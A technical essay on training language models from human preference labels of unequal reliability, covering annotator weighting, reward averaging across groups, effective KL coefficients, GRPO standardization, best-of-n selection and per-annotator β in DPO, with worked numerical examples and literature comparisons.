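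Authority means that annotators have a right to decide because they represent the people the model will affect. Coyne recommends this approach for political controversies. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) takes a related view, preferring the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all hold. If annotators have authority, the only noise is a person's departure from their own settled opinion, so the developer should estimate it from repeated questions or from questions with undisputed answers. After correcting for this noise, the developer should give each person an equal say. Inattention already shrinks a group's margin in the raw labels, and giving its members less weight would reduce their influence a second time.

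The argument from authority also has limits. Coyne thinks annotators have a special right to decide only as members of a random or representative group, and only if the developer has agreed to be bound by that group's decisions. A few dozen contractors chosen for speed or price don't meet that standard, although their disagreement may still be useful evidence.

Coyne argues that developers cannot combine extension and authority, because selecting annotators who agree with them removes the independence that gave those annotators authority. He recommends collecting separate labels for separate qualities. A developer who asks only which response is better cannot follow this advice, because a single label may reflect a factual error, an offensive joke and a taste for bullet points. Coyne also suspects that vague instructions cause some of the disagreement, since annotators must guess whether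 to apply company policy, common opinion or their own views.

### One policy for people who differ

Developers who accept that careful people differ may still have to train one model for all of them. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, suppose that annotators belong to types, each with its own reward, and argue that the policy should maximize the average reward. Choices reveal each type's reward only up to an added constant, so a sensible rule should rank responses the same way whatever the constants are. This rules out maximizing the reward of the worst-off type, because adding a constant to one type's rewards can change which type is worst off. Weighted averages do meet the requirement, and the plain average is the one that gives everyone equal weight.

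A pooled fit can rank two responses differently from the average reward. Suppose 70% of people prefer A by a gap of 1 and 30% prefer B by a gap of 3. The average gap is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, which favors B. But the first group picks A 73% of the time and the second group 5% of the time, so the pool picks A 52.6% of the time and the pooled gap is 0.10 in A's favor. This happens because the logistic curve flattens for large gaps, so a strong preference changes the pooled choice rate little more than a moderate one does. Noisier choices can correct the ranking. In an example with two types and three responses, Shirali and colleagues found that raising the noise temperature from 1 to 2 reversed DPO's ranking of two responses, bringing it into agreement with the average reward.

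Anonymous labels are not enough to solve this problem. A uniform population with a reward gap of 0.10 would also choose A 52.6% of the time, and in that population A has the higher average reward. Shirali and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can learn the ranking by average reward from such data.

The argument for the average assumes that everyone has the same noise temperature. The 30% who reliably chose B may care three times as much, or they may care equally and choose with three times the precision. In the second case the true average gap is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and A should win. Both cases produce the same choices, so a developer who wants to average rewards must first decide what makes one person's unit of reward equal to another's.

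Even with a common temperature, the developer needs to know something about who gave each label. The method that needs the least information uses pairs of labels from the same person, which can be about different prompts. Shirali and colleagues train a model on these pairs to estimate how much reward gaps vary between people, then add a correction for this variance to the DPO loss. In a small simulation with three types of annotator, ordinary DPO favored a compromise, while the corrected version favored the responses with the highest average reward. But the correction is only approximate. In the 70/30 example, the true variance is 3.4, and using that value at the standard strength moves the fitted gap from 0.10 to about 0.50, which is further in the wrong direction.

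An exact method needs a label from every type on every pair and keeps only the pairs on which all types agree. For two equally common types with gaps of 1 and −3, both choose A 3.5% of the time and both choose B 25.6% of the time. The log-odds among these unanimous labels are −2, the sum of the two gaps, because the odds of independent choices multiply and so their logarithms add. Dividing by the number of types gives the correct average of −1.

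However, the method discards 71% of the pairs in this example, and that share grows with the number of types. On close calls, ten types would all agree only about 0.2% of the time. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss function in the class they study that trains the policy directly and reaches the right answer with unlimited data must ignore every pair on which the types disagree. The alternative is to fit a separate reward model for each type, average their scores and use the result to relabel the data. This uses all the labels but takes more computation to train, and each type has to supply enough labels for its own model.

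Researchers tested the exact method with an 8-billion-parameter language model and three simulated annotator types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The method raised a reward model's agreement with the average reward from 89.6% to 93.9%, and DPO's from 67.4% to 71.7%. The researchers drew new labels for each pair until all three types agreed, so they lost no pairs. Real annotators would have had to supply all those extra labels.

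### Checks before reducing anyone's weight

A developer with a list of low-scoring annotators should first find out who they are. With records of language, profession or background, the developer can compare each group's share of the labels with its share of the total weight, as with the minority whose share fell from 30% to 6%. Without such records, the developer can check whether the low scorers agree with one another. Two annotators like Tomas would choose the same response 82% of the time, and two like Ines only 51%. Scores based on consistency need the same scrutiny, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent annotators also rated prompts as less harmful.

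The next step is to measure each person's agreement with the group separately for each topic. Tomas agrees with the group on 90% of the pairs where the two camps prefer the same response and 10% of the pairs where they differ, while Ines agrees on 58% of each kind. About 50 labels per topic are enough to detect a difference this large. When someone disagrees on only one topic, an expert on that topic should review the disputed pairs before the developer changes any weights. The person's labels on other topics should keep their full weight.

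An annotator who guesses should also disagree with the group about equally often whether the group preferred the longer response or the shorter one. The developer can check this by comparing the annotator's disagreement rates on the two sets of pairs. Someone who disagrees on 60% of the pairs where the group preferred the longer response, but only 10% of those where it preferred the shorter one, prefers brevity, and lowering that person's precision would misdescribe the labels. A separate term for length would fit them better, if the developer considers the preference a bias and not an opinion. The same comparison works for formatting, refusals and position on the screen.

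Finally, the developer can fit the reward with and without the new weights and list the pairs on which the preferred response changes. Someone who knows the subject can then choose the better response in a sample of these pairs, without seeing which fit preferred which response. If that person sides with the down-weighted annotators about as often as with the other annotators, the weights are probably removing opinions along with noise.

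## What unequal noise does to a KL-regularized policy

Differences in reliability that a developer leaves uncorrected pass from the reward to the policy. Suppose all the labels on prompt x have precision γ_x, and a flexible reward model learns each prompt's choice frequencies exactly. Its reward for that prompt is then γ_x times the true one, and the best policy is

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(γ_x r(x, y)/λ).

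Optimizing the true reward with a KL coefficient of λ/γ_x would produce the same policy. The developer sets one coefficient, but the *effective KL coefficient* varies by prompt and is larger where the annotators were noisier.

For example, suppose two prompts each have two possible responses, which the reference policy is equally likely to write, and the true gap between the responses is 2. Careful annotators (precision 1) labeled one prompt, and careless annotators (precision 0.25) labeled the other. The table shows how often the trained policy writes the better response and its KL divergence from the reference policy in nats (units based on the natural logarithm).

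| λ | Careful labels: share | KL | Careless labels: share | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73.1% | 0.11 | 56.2% | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 98.2% | 0.60 | 73.1% | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 99.97% | 0.69 | 88.1% | 0.33 |
| 0.125 | almost 100% | 0.69 | 98.2% | 0.60 |

Changing λ shifts both policies but never makes them equal. Lowering λ from 0.5 to 0.125 gives the carelessly labeled prompt the same policy that the carefully labeled prompt had at λ = 0.5. But at λ = 0.125, the policy on the carefully labeled prompt produces the worse response about once in nine million samples.

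With two equally likely responses, the divergence can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so that example understates the imbalance. If the true rewards of the reference policy's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, training raises the average reward by γ_x/λ at a divergence of ½(γ_x/λ)². At λ = 0.5, the careful prompt gains 2 units of reward with a divergence of 2 nats, and the careless one gains 0.5 units with a divergence of 0.125 nats. The careful prompt accounts for 94% of the total divergence.

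The two prompts gain 1.25 units on average, but they would gain 1.46 at the same average divergence if their effective coefficients were equal. In general, unequal precision across prompts multiplies the gain by 1/√(1 + v²), where v is the standard deviation of the precisions divided by their mean. The loss is 14% here, where v is 0.6, but would be only 2% if v were 0.2.

Automatic tuning of λ can compensate for a shared noise level, but it doesn't remove this imbalance. The controller in *Pixelis* (2026), which keeps the average divergence near 0.15 nats per token, would multiply all the effective coefficients by the same factor, so their ratios wouldn't change.

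Developers who combine public data sets may face precision differences as large as the one in the example. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used software that flagged 3.6% of the labels in HelpSteer, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP as suspicious. If the first two figures were rates of random flipping, close calls in HelpSteer would have about four times the effective precision of those in HH-RLHF. The true ratio is uncertain, because such software can also flag correct labels on hard items.

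### Separating excellent responses from good ones

When annotators of differing precision label the same prompt, they cause a further distortion that no single coefficient for that prompt can undo. The pooled curve flattens as the true gap between responses grows, so the policy distinguishes poorly between responses that are both much better than their competitors.

Suppose the reference policy produces an ordinary response 90% of the time, a good one 9% of the time and an excellent one 1% of the time, with true rewards of 0, 1 and 3. The pool is again half precision-2 annotators and half coin-flippers, and they compare good and excellent responses only with ordinary ones. The fitted rewards are 0, 0.80 and 1.09. Going from good to excellent adds twice as much true reward as going from ordinary to good, but only about a third as much fitted reward.

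| Reward and coefficient | Ordinary | Good | Excellent | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0 |
| True reward, λ = 0.5 | 16% | 12% | 72% | 2.84 |
| Pooled reward, λ = 0.5 | 63% | 31% | 6% | 0.27 |
| Pooled reward, λ = 0.12 | 1% | 46% | 53% | 2.84 |

At λ = 0.5, the policy trained on the pooled reward rarely produces the excellent response. Lowering λ until the divergence matches the intended 2.84 nats recovers much of the loss, but the policy still produces the good response 46% of the time. It almost never produces ordinary responses, which the pooled reward separates clearly from the rest, and less of its divergence goes toward choosing between the good and excellent responses.

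In this design, the effective coefficient at a given gap is λ divided by the slope of the pooled curve at that gap. With λ = 0.5, the coefficient is 0.5 for responses close to the ordinary one, about 1 for responses one unit better, and 38 for responses three units better. If the less precise half had precision 0.5 instead of 0, the slope would level off near 0.5 and the coefficient near 1, so the distortion would be much milder.

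### Is caution right where labels are noisy?

When labels are scarce, noisier labels leave more uncertainty about the reward. This might justify the unequal coefficients, which keep the policy closer to the reference policy where labels are noisy. But more labels reduce that uncertainty without reducing the noise in each label, so the justification weakens as labels accumulate.

In the two-prompt example, a developer who knows the precision can estimate the true gap from n careless labels with a standard error of about 8.3/√n. With 10,000 labels on the pair, or the same amount of information from similar pairs, the standard error is about 0.08, compared with a true gap of 2. The uncorrected fit still gives the better response a probability of only 73.1%.

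The KL objective is linear in the reward, so the policy with the highest expected value is the one optimized for the *posterior mean*, the average reward given everything the developer knows. For a developer who wants that highest expected value, this also determines the right amount of caution. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the posterior mean in its proofs because a policy's expected score under it equals the policy's expected true reward.

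The posterior mean does shrink uncertain gaps. If gaps vary around zero with a standard deviation of 2, an estimate with standard error s shrinks by a factor of about 4/(4 + s²). The table applies this to an estimated gap of 2 on each prompt, with λ = 0.5. (The approximation is crude for six labels.)

| Labels | Careless: gap used | Better response's share | Careful: gap used | Better response's share |
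|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.52 | 74% | 1.43 | 95% |
| 100 | 1.71 | 97% | 1.95 | 98% |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 98% | 2.00 | 98% |
| Any number, uncorrected fit | 0.50 | 73% | 2.00 | 98% |

For the careless prompt, the uncorrected fit is about as conservative as it should be with six labels, but far too conservative with 100. For the careful prompt, it is not conservative at all, even when only a handful of labels support the estimate.

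Some developers want more caution than the posterior mean provides, because a policy seeks out responses whose rewards the model overestimates. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a formula for this by imagining an adversary who can lower the rewards but pays a KL cost for departing from the developer's beliefs. If those beliefs about a response's reward follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance s², the policy should use

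μ − s²/(2λ).

(The same paper shows that a different starting assumption leads to a plus sign, so the penalty reflects a decision to be cautious and isn't a consequence of uncertainty alone.)

This penalty affects the policy differently from noisy labels. Consider two responses with the same estimated reward, where the developer knows one reward exactly and the other only to within a standard deviation of 1. At λ = 0.5, the penalty shifts the policy from an even split to 88% for the known response, while noisy labels would leave the split even. If every response to a prompt is equally uncertain, the penalty lowers all their rewards equally and the policy doesn't change, whereas noisy labels would shrink every gap between rewards.

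The penalty should also fade as data accumulate. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) subtracts an estimate of the reward's error and notes that the learned reward converges to the true reward given unlimited samples that cover the relevant features. It measures uncertainty relative to a reference point because comparisons determine only differences in reward. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) gives the uncertainty penalty its own coefficient, so a developer can adjust it independently of λ.

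To use such a penalty, the developer has to estimate the uncertainty, commonly by training several reward models and measuring how much they disagree. Hahami and colleagues calculate that with five models, the estimated variance has a typical error of about 71%. Models trained on the same pooled labels also learn the same compressed gaps, so their agreement doesn't show that the scale is right.

Research on how far to optimize a reward suggests that the right amount of caution depends on the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the achievable gain grows roughly as √(min(K, log M)), where K is the allowed divergence and M is the number of comparisons, so K should grow with log M. The same form holds under Bradley-Terry noise, although the pattern may take more comparisons to appear.

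The test of the dependence on M used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true rewards and smaller reward models trained on its choices. In the noisy version, 33.6% of the 300,000 labels differed from the noise-free ones. The best achievable reward still followed √(log M) closely, with an R² of about 0.95, compared with 0.99 for clean labels.

The defense therefore holds on prompts where noisy labels are also scarce, such as those on a rare topic or with responses unlike any in the training data. It can also hold if the annotators share a bias that more labels will not remove, though then their precision is a poor guide to how far the policy should move. In both cases, staying close to the reference policy helps only if that policy is good, a condition Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues set for a KL penalty to work with a flawed reward. If the reference policy's medical answers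 were poor and a careless crew labeled them, the larger effective coefficient would preserve the poor answers.

### Correcting the reward

Fitting a precision for each annotator addresses both distortions, because with enough linked data the rewards share a common unit and large gaps keep their size. Errors in the fitted precisions still affect the policy. If a crew's estimated precision is half its true value, the fitted reward gaps on that crew's prompts double and the effective KL coefficient on those prompts halves.

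Correcting the scale also enlarges random errors. Multiplying the rewards on the carelessly labeled prompt by 4 restores the gap of 2, but it also multiplies the reward model's errors on that prompt by 4. Where labels are scarce, the developer should combine the correction with shrinkage or an uncertainty penalty, because otherwise the policy that moved too little will exploit these errors instead.

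Calibration on items labeled by the same annotators needs less modeling. The developer has these annotators judge some pairs from every topic, then fits σ(c·g) to their labels separately for each topic, where g is the reward model's gap for a pair. Multiplying each topic's rewards by its c puts all the rewards in the same unit. In the example, annotators with precision 1 would give c = 1 for the careful topic and c = 4 for the careless one. If the true gaps are about 1, then 100 of these labels per topic determine c to within about 23%, and the effective coefficient has a similar error.

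A single factor c cannot restore large gaps that pooling has compressed within a topic. With enough common labels, the developer could fit an increasing curve instead. Calibration, like any link between topics, also requires the common annotators to be equally precise on every topic.

Scores from another source can replace the common labels. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains a model to predict a mean reward and a variance for each response. Comparisons alone cannot separate the two, so the method adds rough scores for individual responses, which can come from an outside reward model. If that model was trained on pooled labels, its scores may have the same distortions. For human ratings, *PEBS* estimates how each rater shifts and stretches the scale, and shrinks these estimates to limit the effect of sparse data.

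### Correcting the policy's training

A developer can instead leave the reward as it is and choose λ separately for each prompt, so that every prompt reaches the same divergence. γ_x then no longer affects the policy, because the policy depends only on γ_x/λ. With a target of 0.60 nats, the careful prompt gets λ = 0.5, the careless one gets λ = 0.125, and both policies produce the better response 98.2% of the time.

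However, a per-prompt target also removes real differences in how much there is to gain. On a prompt whose two responses differ by only 0.02, it would lower λ to 0.005 and again favor the slightly better response 98.2% of the time. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) adapts the coefficient for each training example in DPO, but it does so based on the model's own outputs and does not estimate annotator noise.

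Many developers already remove the scale of each prompt's rewards without intending to correct for noise. In *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method, the model writes a group of responses to each prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If γ_x multiplies every reward in the group, it also multiplies the standard deviation, so the division cancels it.

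Standardization has the same fault as a per-prompt target, in a stronger form. With two responses per group, it keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards (*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, 2026), so a trivial difference counts as much as a large one.

Larger groups bring another problem. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that for right-or-wrong rewards and very large groups, GRPO maximizes 2 arcsin √p instead of p, the probability of a right answer. It therefore weights an increase in p on a prompt by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 when p is 50% and 4.6 when p is 5% or 95%.

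The same formula applies to the two-response example, with p as the share of the better response, because standardization cancels the size of the gap. With a KL penalty added to the loss, training would settle where

1/√(p(1 − p)) = λ ln(p/(1 − p)).

This equation has no solution when λ is below about 1.5. At λ = 0.5, the penalty never balances the push toward the better response, so that response's share approaches 100% whether the true gap is 2 or 0.02. The effect is weaker with finite groups because the push stops whenever all the sampled responses are the same.

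Experiments confirm that standardization can make a policy too extreme. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained a language model to forecast events, using rewards that are highest on average when the stated probabilities are honest. Standardization made the model's probabilities too extreme and worsened its forecast scores, but the answer it rated most likely was right about as often. The rewards came from real outcomes, so annotator noise played no part.

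Standardization also magnifies the reward model's errors. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) writes each reward as a true value plus an error and notes that dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the error when the true values are close together. Noisy labels worsen this by shrinking the true part. Suppose that at precision 1 the true part has a standard deviation of 1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, so errors make up 20% of the variance within a group. At precision 0.25, the true part's standard deviation falls to 0.25 and errors make up 80% of the variance. The standardized rewards push the policy equally hard in both cases.

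In that paper's experiment, removing the division raised the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter model trained with a Bradley-Terry reward from 57.0% to 61.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where another model judges the responses. It also made the responses slightly more varied. On mathematics problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards, the division made little difference. The experiment didn't vary label noise, so it shows that standardizing an imperfect reward can hurt performance, but not whether the benefit of removing unequal scales would ever outweigh that harm.

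### Selecting the best of several responses

In *best-of-n sampling*, the model writes n responses to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Sun and colleagues argue that this choice depends only on the order of the rewards, not their scale, so neither γ_x nor a flattened curve affects it as long as the order within the prompt is right.

In the example with ordinary, good and excellent responses, selecting the best of 128 returns the excellent one 72% of the time with either the true or the pooled reward. The divergence from the reference policy is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 3.86 nats for n = 128, however noisy the labels were. A developer can also train the model on the selected responses, which avoids generating 128 responses for every user.

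This invariance covers changes of scale but not random errors in the scores. *Whether or Where?* (2026) considers a reward model whose errors are normally distributed, with a spread that depends on the true reward. As n grows, the selected response's true reward approaches the level at which the errors are most spread out, even if that level is below average. If careless annotators judged most of the weak responses, and there were too few labels to average out their mistakes, a large n could favor weak responses that happened to score well.

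Best-of-n also compares responses only within a prompt. Someone who uses the rewards to select the best 30% of responses across all prompts, or to refuse when no response scores above a threshold, again needs a common scale.

| Method | Unequal scale between prompts | Compressed large gaps | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted precisions | Corrects it if annotators work across topics | Corrects them | Cannot detect noise that belongs to the prompt |
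| Calibration on common items | Corrects it by topic | Needs a fitted curve | Assumes the common annotators are equally precise on all topics |
| KL target per prompt | Removes it | Leaves them | Pushes equally hard where responses barely differ |
| Standardization in GRPO | Removes it | Leaves them | Magnifies trivial differences and reward errors |
| Best-of-n | Unaffected by it | Unaffected by them | Needs many samples and a correct order |

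### Experiments with noisy preferences

Most experiments on preference noise apply the same noise to every annotator and prompt. Sun and colleagues trained reward models on 40,000 simulated labels, varying a shared precision so that between 5% and 38% of the labels were wrong. They then measured the true reward of the response each model ranked highest out of 500. This reward fell as errors increased. The Bradley-Terry model did better than a simple classifier when fewer than about 10% of labels were wrong, but the classifier's results declined less as noise increased. Since best-of-n ignores the scale of the rewards, this design can detect only errors in how a model ranks responses.

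Aouad and colleagues also used a single temperature for their noisy labels. To imitate a KL-regularized policy, they reweighted 8,192 sampled responses per prompt by the exponential of the fitted reward, so their method is sensitive to the reward's scale. But they searched for the best divergence for each reward model, which compensates for any shared shrinkage.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced a share of the training labels with random ones and measured how often the reward model ranked pairs correctly, but did not train a policy. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, fell from 84.3% to 75.7% when half the labels were random. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) trained policies with an explicit reward model, but added noise by reversing the labels on a fixed share of pairs chosen uniformly at random.

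*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest experiment to this situation. It used yes-or-no labels on single responses and flipped each label with a probability that depended on the response. The method uses a small set of clean labels to estimate a separate noise rate for each response, then corrects the loss. On safety data, the reward model's R² was 0.65 with no correction, 0.69 with one noise rate for all responses and 0.80 with separate rates.

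They then used the safety reward models to train policies with GRPO. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's safety score on HarmBench, a test with harmful requests, was 0.67 with the uncorrected reward, 0.75 with the best competing correction and 0.79 with theirs. This is good evidence that correcting uneven noise can improve a policy. The experiment doesn't test the effective KL coefficient, because the noise depended on the response, not on the annotator or the prompt. Standard GRPO would also remove any reward scale shared by all responses to a prompt.

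Other studies let reliability differ between annotators but lack either a separate reward model or a reference policy. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates the reliability of 227 real annotators in MultiPref, and *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) also estimates individual reliability, but both train the policy without a separate reward model. The simulated walking robots described earlier learned from annotators of unequal precision, but they had no reference policy to stay close to.

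None of these experiments combines precision that varies by annotator or prompt, an explicit reward model, and a language model trained with a KL penalty. The effective coefficient λ/γ_x and the percentages in the examples are therefore derived from the Bradley-Terry model and the formula for the best policy, not measured. The setup of Aouad and colleagues could be used to test them directly by labeling half the prompts at temperature 1 and half at temperature 4, fitting one reward model to all of them, and comparing the trained policy's KL divergence on new prompts of each kind. If the reward model can distinguish the two kinds of prompt and true rewards are roughly normal, the divergence should be about 16 times as large on the temperature-1 prompts. A ratio near 1 would mean that the shared parameters had averaged the two scales.

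## Training a policy directly on labels of unequal quality

DPO trains the policy on the labels themselves, so there is no separate reward to recalibrate first, and any correction for unequal annotators has to go into the loss. When all annotators have the same precision γ, the DPO parameter β equals λγ, the KL coefficient times the precision. When they differ, the same derivation gives each annotator k a separate value,

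β_k = λγ_k,

and each of that annotator's labels adds −ln σ(β_kΔ) to the loss. Here Δ is still the log-ratio difference, meaning how much more training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response than that of the rejected one. The developer chooses λ, which is the same for everyone, while γ_k describes the annotator. Standard DPO uses one β for all labels and so assumes equal precision.

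In the earlier example, two annotators judge the same true gap, one with half the precision of the other. For each annotator, the DPO loss is lowest when Δ equals the log-odds of that annotator's choices divided by β.

| Annotator | Better response chosen | Log-odds | Target Δ with β = 0.1 for both | Target Δ with separate β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | 90% | 2.20 | 22.0 | 22.0 (β = 0.1) |
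| Half as precise | 75% | 1.10 | 11.0 | 22.0 (β = 0.05) |

If the two annotators label the same pair equally often and share a β of 0.1, 82.5% of the pooled labels favor the better response and the target is 15.5. With a separate β for each annotator, both sets of labels give a target of 22.0. But as with a fitted reward, halving the estimated precision of a precise annotator doubles the target, to about 44.

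### The target and the speed

A lower β raises the target but shrinks the gradient that moves the policy toward it. For a single label, the derivative of the loss with respect to Δ is −βσ(−βΔ), which equals −β/2 at the start of training, when the policy matches the reference policy. In Kruzhilov's experiment, the size of the first gradient divided by β varied by only about 2% over a 20-fold range of β.

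A quarter of the noisier annotator's labels in the example favor the worse response, so the average initial push toward the better one is β(0.75 − 0.5), or 0.025 at β = 0.1 and 0.0125 at β = 0.05. Halving β doubles the distance to the target and halves the push, so if Δ could move freely under plain gradient descent, covering a given fraction of the distance would take four times as many steps. The run with β = 0.05 would stay behind the run with β = 0.1 until both had reached a Δ of nearly 10. A developer who lowers β for noisy annotators and stops training early may therefore move the policy less on their pairs, the opposite of the intended correction.

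Kruzhilov models the end of training with a tolerance τ, the size below which a gradient no longer has any real effect. For a pair whose labels all agree, training then stops at

Δ = (1/β) ln(β/τ − 1).

If β is at most 2τ, the first gradient is no larger than the tolerance and the policy stays at the reference. The final Δ is largest when β is about 4.6τ and falls again for higher values. In his main experiment, τ was about 0.0006. The formula then gives no movement at β = 0.001, a Δ of about 424 at β = 0.002 and 275 at β = 0.01. The values in the example, 0.05 and 0.1, are far above this range, but τ depends on the learning rate and the length of the run, so this range does too.

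To separate the two effects, Kruzhilov divides the loss by β and subtracts a constant, which gives

(1/β) ln((1 + e^(−βΔ))/2).

The new loss has the same minimum as the DPO loss, but its derivative is −σ(−βΔ), which starts at −½ whatever β is, so β sets the target and the learning rate sets the speed. Under plain gradient descent, multiplying the learning rate by β makes the new loss reproduce a standard run, and in his experiments the two versions followed nearly the same path. He doesn't claim that the new loss trains better models than a well-tuned standard one.

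When annotators have different β values, it is better to divide the whole loss by one constant, such as the average β, and then train long enough for the fit on pairs with only noisy labels to stop changing. Dividing each label's loss by its annotator's own β_k would give every label the same initial push, so a careless vote would count as much as a careful one. The targets would still be correct given unlimited labels, but the fit on close pairs would lose the benefit of weighting labels by reliability. If the two annotators in the example each supply half the labels, the fit on those pairs would need about 11% more labels for the same accuracy. Adaptive optimizers such as AdamW largely cancel a factor that all labels share, but not differences between annotators in the same batch.

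The DPO loss is also a poor guide for choosing β, because it depends on β and Δ only through their product. In one of Kruzhilov's comparisons, a run with β = 0.01 and another with β = 0.02 and half the learning rate had almost identical validation losses. Yet their divergences from the reference policy differed by a factor of about three. Their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 differed by about 14 percentage points. (Length control corrects for the AI judge's preference for long answers.)

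### What existing methods use to vary β

Several methods vary β during training, but most of them do so for reasons other than annotator noise. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, start from the observation that the best β depends on the data. On ordinary human comparisons, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut a small model's win rate from 42% to 33%. On pairs where they had replaced the rejected response with a weak model's output, a higher β helped. Their method therefore adjusts β for each batch according to the policy's own reward margin, M = β₀Δ:

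β = [1 + α(M̄ − M₀)]β₀.

M̄ is the average margin in the batch, M₀ is a running average over past batches, β₀ is usually 0.1, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. Batches of clearly separated pairs get a higher β than batches of close pairs. The method also drops a fifth of each batch, mostly pairs with unusual margins.

This rule does not correct for noise. If one annotator of constant precision labeled everything, β should be the same for close and easy pairs, because the Bradley-Terry model already predicts more mistakes on close pairs. Lowering β on close pairs inflates their small gaps. For example, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the target for a pair with log-odds of 0.4 from 4 to 8. The experiment behind the rule also has little to do with annotators, since nobody judged the pairs with replaced responses.

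On a dialogue data set, the method raised the win rates of three models of increasing size from 26.2% to 30.2%, from 42.8% to 48.7% and from 51.5% to 57.1%. But setting β separately for each pair worked badly. When 40% of the pairs had replaced responses, ordinary DPO won 29.2% of comparisons, the batch rule 34.9% and the per-pair rule 16.8%. The batch rule cannot distinguish between annotators, however, because it sets a single β for each random batch, which contains labels from many of them.

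*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* presents ε-DPO, a per-pair method that did work. For each pair, it estimates how well the policy would separate the two responses if β were slightly lower or slightly higher. This needs no extra training, because moving the current policy's outputs slightly further from the reference policy's approximates training with a lower β, and moving them closer approximates training with a higher one. The pair gets the lower β if the separation improves steadily as β falls, and the higher β if it improves as β rises.

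According to the paper, ε-DPO tends to give a higher β to pairs the policy is unsure about, which is the opposite of what β-DPO does. Both methods beat a fixed β. On AlpacaEval 2, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model had a length-controlled win rate of 40.3% with DPO, 43.4% with β-DPO and 46.4% with ε-DPO. Since the two rules move β in opposite directions on these pairs, at most one of them can be tracking label noise.

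He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SP²DPO*, set β before training begins. Three language models, each with three different prompts, rated 59,960 pairs on two scales from 0 to 1: how large the difference between the responses was, and how confident the rater was that the recorded preference was right. The formula is

β = 0.03 + 0.27 × size × confidence.

A large difference (0.8) with a confidence of 1 gives β = 0.25, while the same difference with a confidence of 0.5 gives 0.14. The confidence rating is an informal measure of label quality, and lowering β for doubtful labels agrees with the precision model. Adjusting β by the size rating does not agree with that model, for the same reason as in β-DPO.

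He and colleagues describe a higher β as enforcing a preference more strongly, whereas Wu and colleagues describe a lower β as the more aggressive choice. Both are partly right, because a higher β pushes the policy harder at the start of training, while a lower β lets the policy change more by the end.

The results for this method are modest. Averaging over all raters and prompts gave slightly lower length-controlled win rates than DPO with a tuned β on all three models tested that way (for example, 34.2% against 34.8% for Llama 3.1). The best single configuration beat tuned DPO on two of four models, by 0.1 and 1.1 points, but the researchers picked that configuration using the same benchmark. Random values of β did worse than values based on the ratings on the three models where they tried both, so the ratings contain some information.

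He and colleagues also prove that changing β for a pair is not equivalent to multiplying its loss by a weight. A weight w multiplies the derivative, −βσ(−βΔ), by w at every Δ. Changing β alters the derivative by a factor that depends on Δ, so it also moves the point where conflicting labels balance. In the earlier example, halving the weight of the noisier annotator's labels would leave their target at 11.0.

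Of these methods, only MixDPO has a model of noise behind it. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, treat β as a random draw from a population and use the loss

−ln E[σ(βΔ)],

where the average is over a log-normal or gamma distribution that the method learns along with the policy. This is the curve for a pool of annotators with different precisions, with a continuous distribution in place of the label shares w_k. It allows for the flattening of the pooled curve at large gaps, and it needs no record of who gave each label. It therefore cannot give more weight to a careful annotator's labels.

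The labels can't determine the mean of β, which equals λ times the average precision, just as they can't determine β in ordinary DPO. If the mean is learned, training can therefore set a KL penalty that the data contain no information about. It would be safer to fix the mean and learn only the spread around it. The researchers interpret the variance of β as a measure of how much a data set's annotators differ, and it ended lower on Anthropic's HH data than on the more diverse PRISM. But the mean was also lower on HH, and shrinking every β by the same factor lowers the variance even if annotators differ as much as before. The standard deviation divided by the mean would avoid this problem.

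On PRISM, MixDPO raised a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate against its own starting point from 51.1% to 59.6% with the log-normal distribution and to 62.3% with the gamma. On HH, the log-normal version gained 2.4 points, but the gamma version fell from 69.3% to 58.2%. If annotators on HH were alike, the learned distribution should have narrowed to a point and MixDPO should have matched DPO. The DPO baseline used β = 0.1 without tuning, so part of the gain on PRISM may come from a better average β.

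| Method | What determines β | Typical β on close pairs | Noise model |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-DPO | Average reward margin in the batch | Lower | None |
| ε-DPO | Whether a slightly different β would separate the pair better | Higher | None |
| SP²DPO | AI ratings of the difference and of the label | Lower | None, but uses rated confidence |
| MixDPO | A learned population distribution | Same distribution as for other pairs | Precision model without annotator identities |

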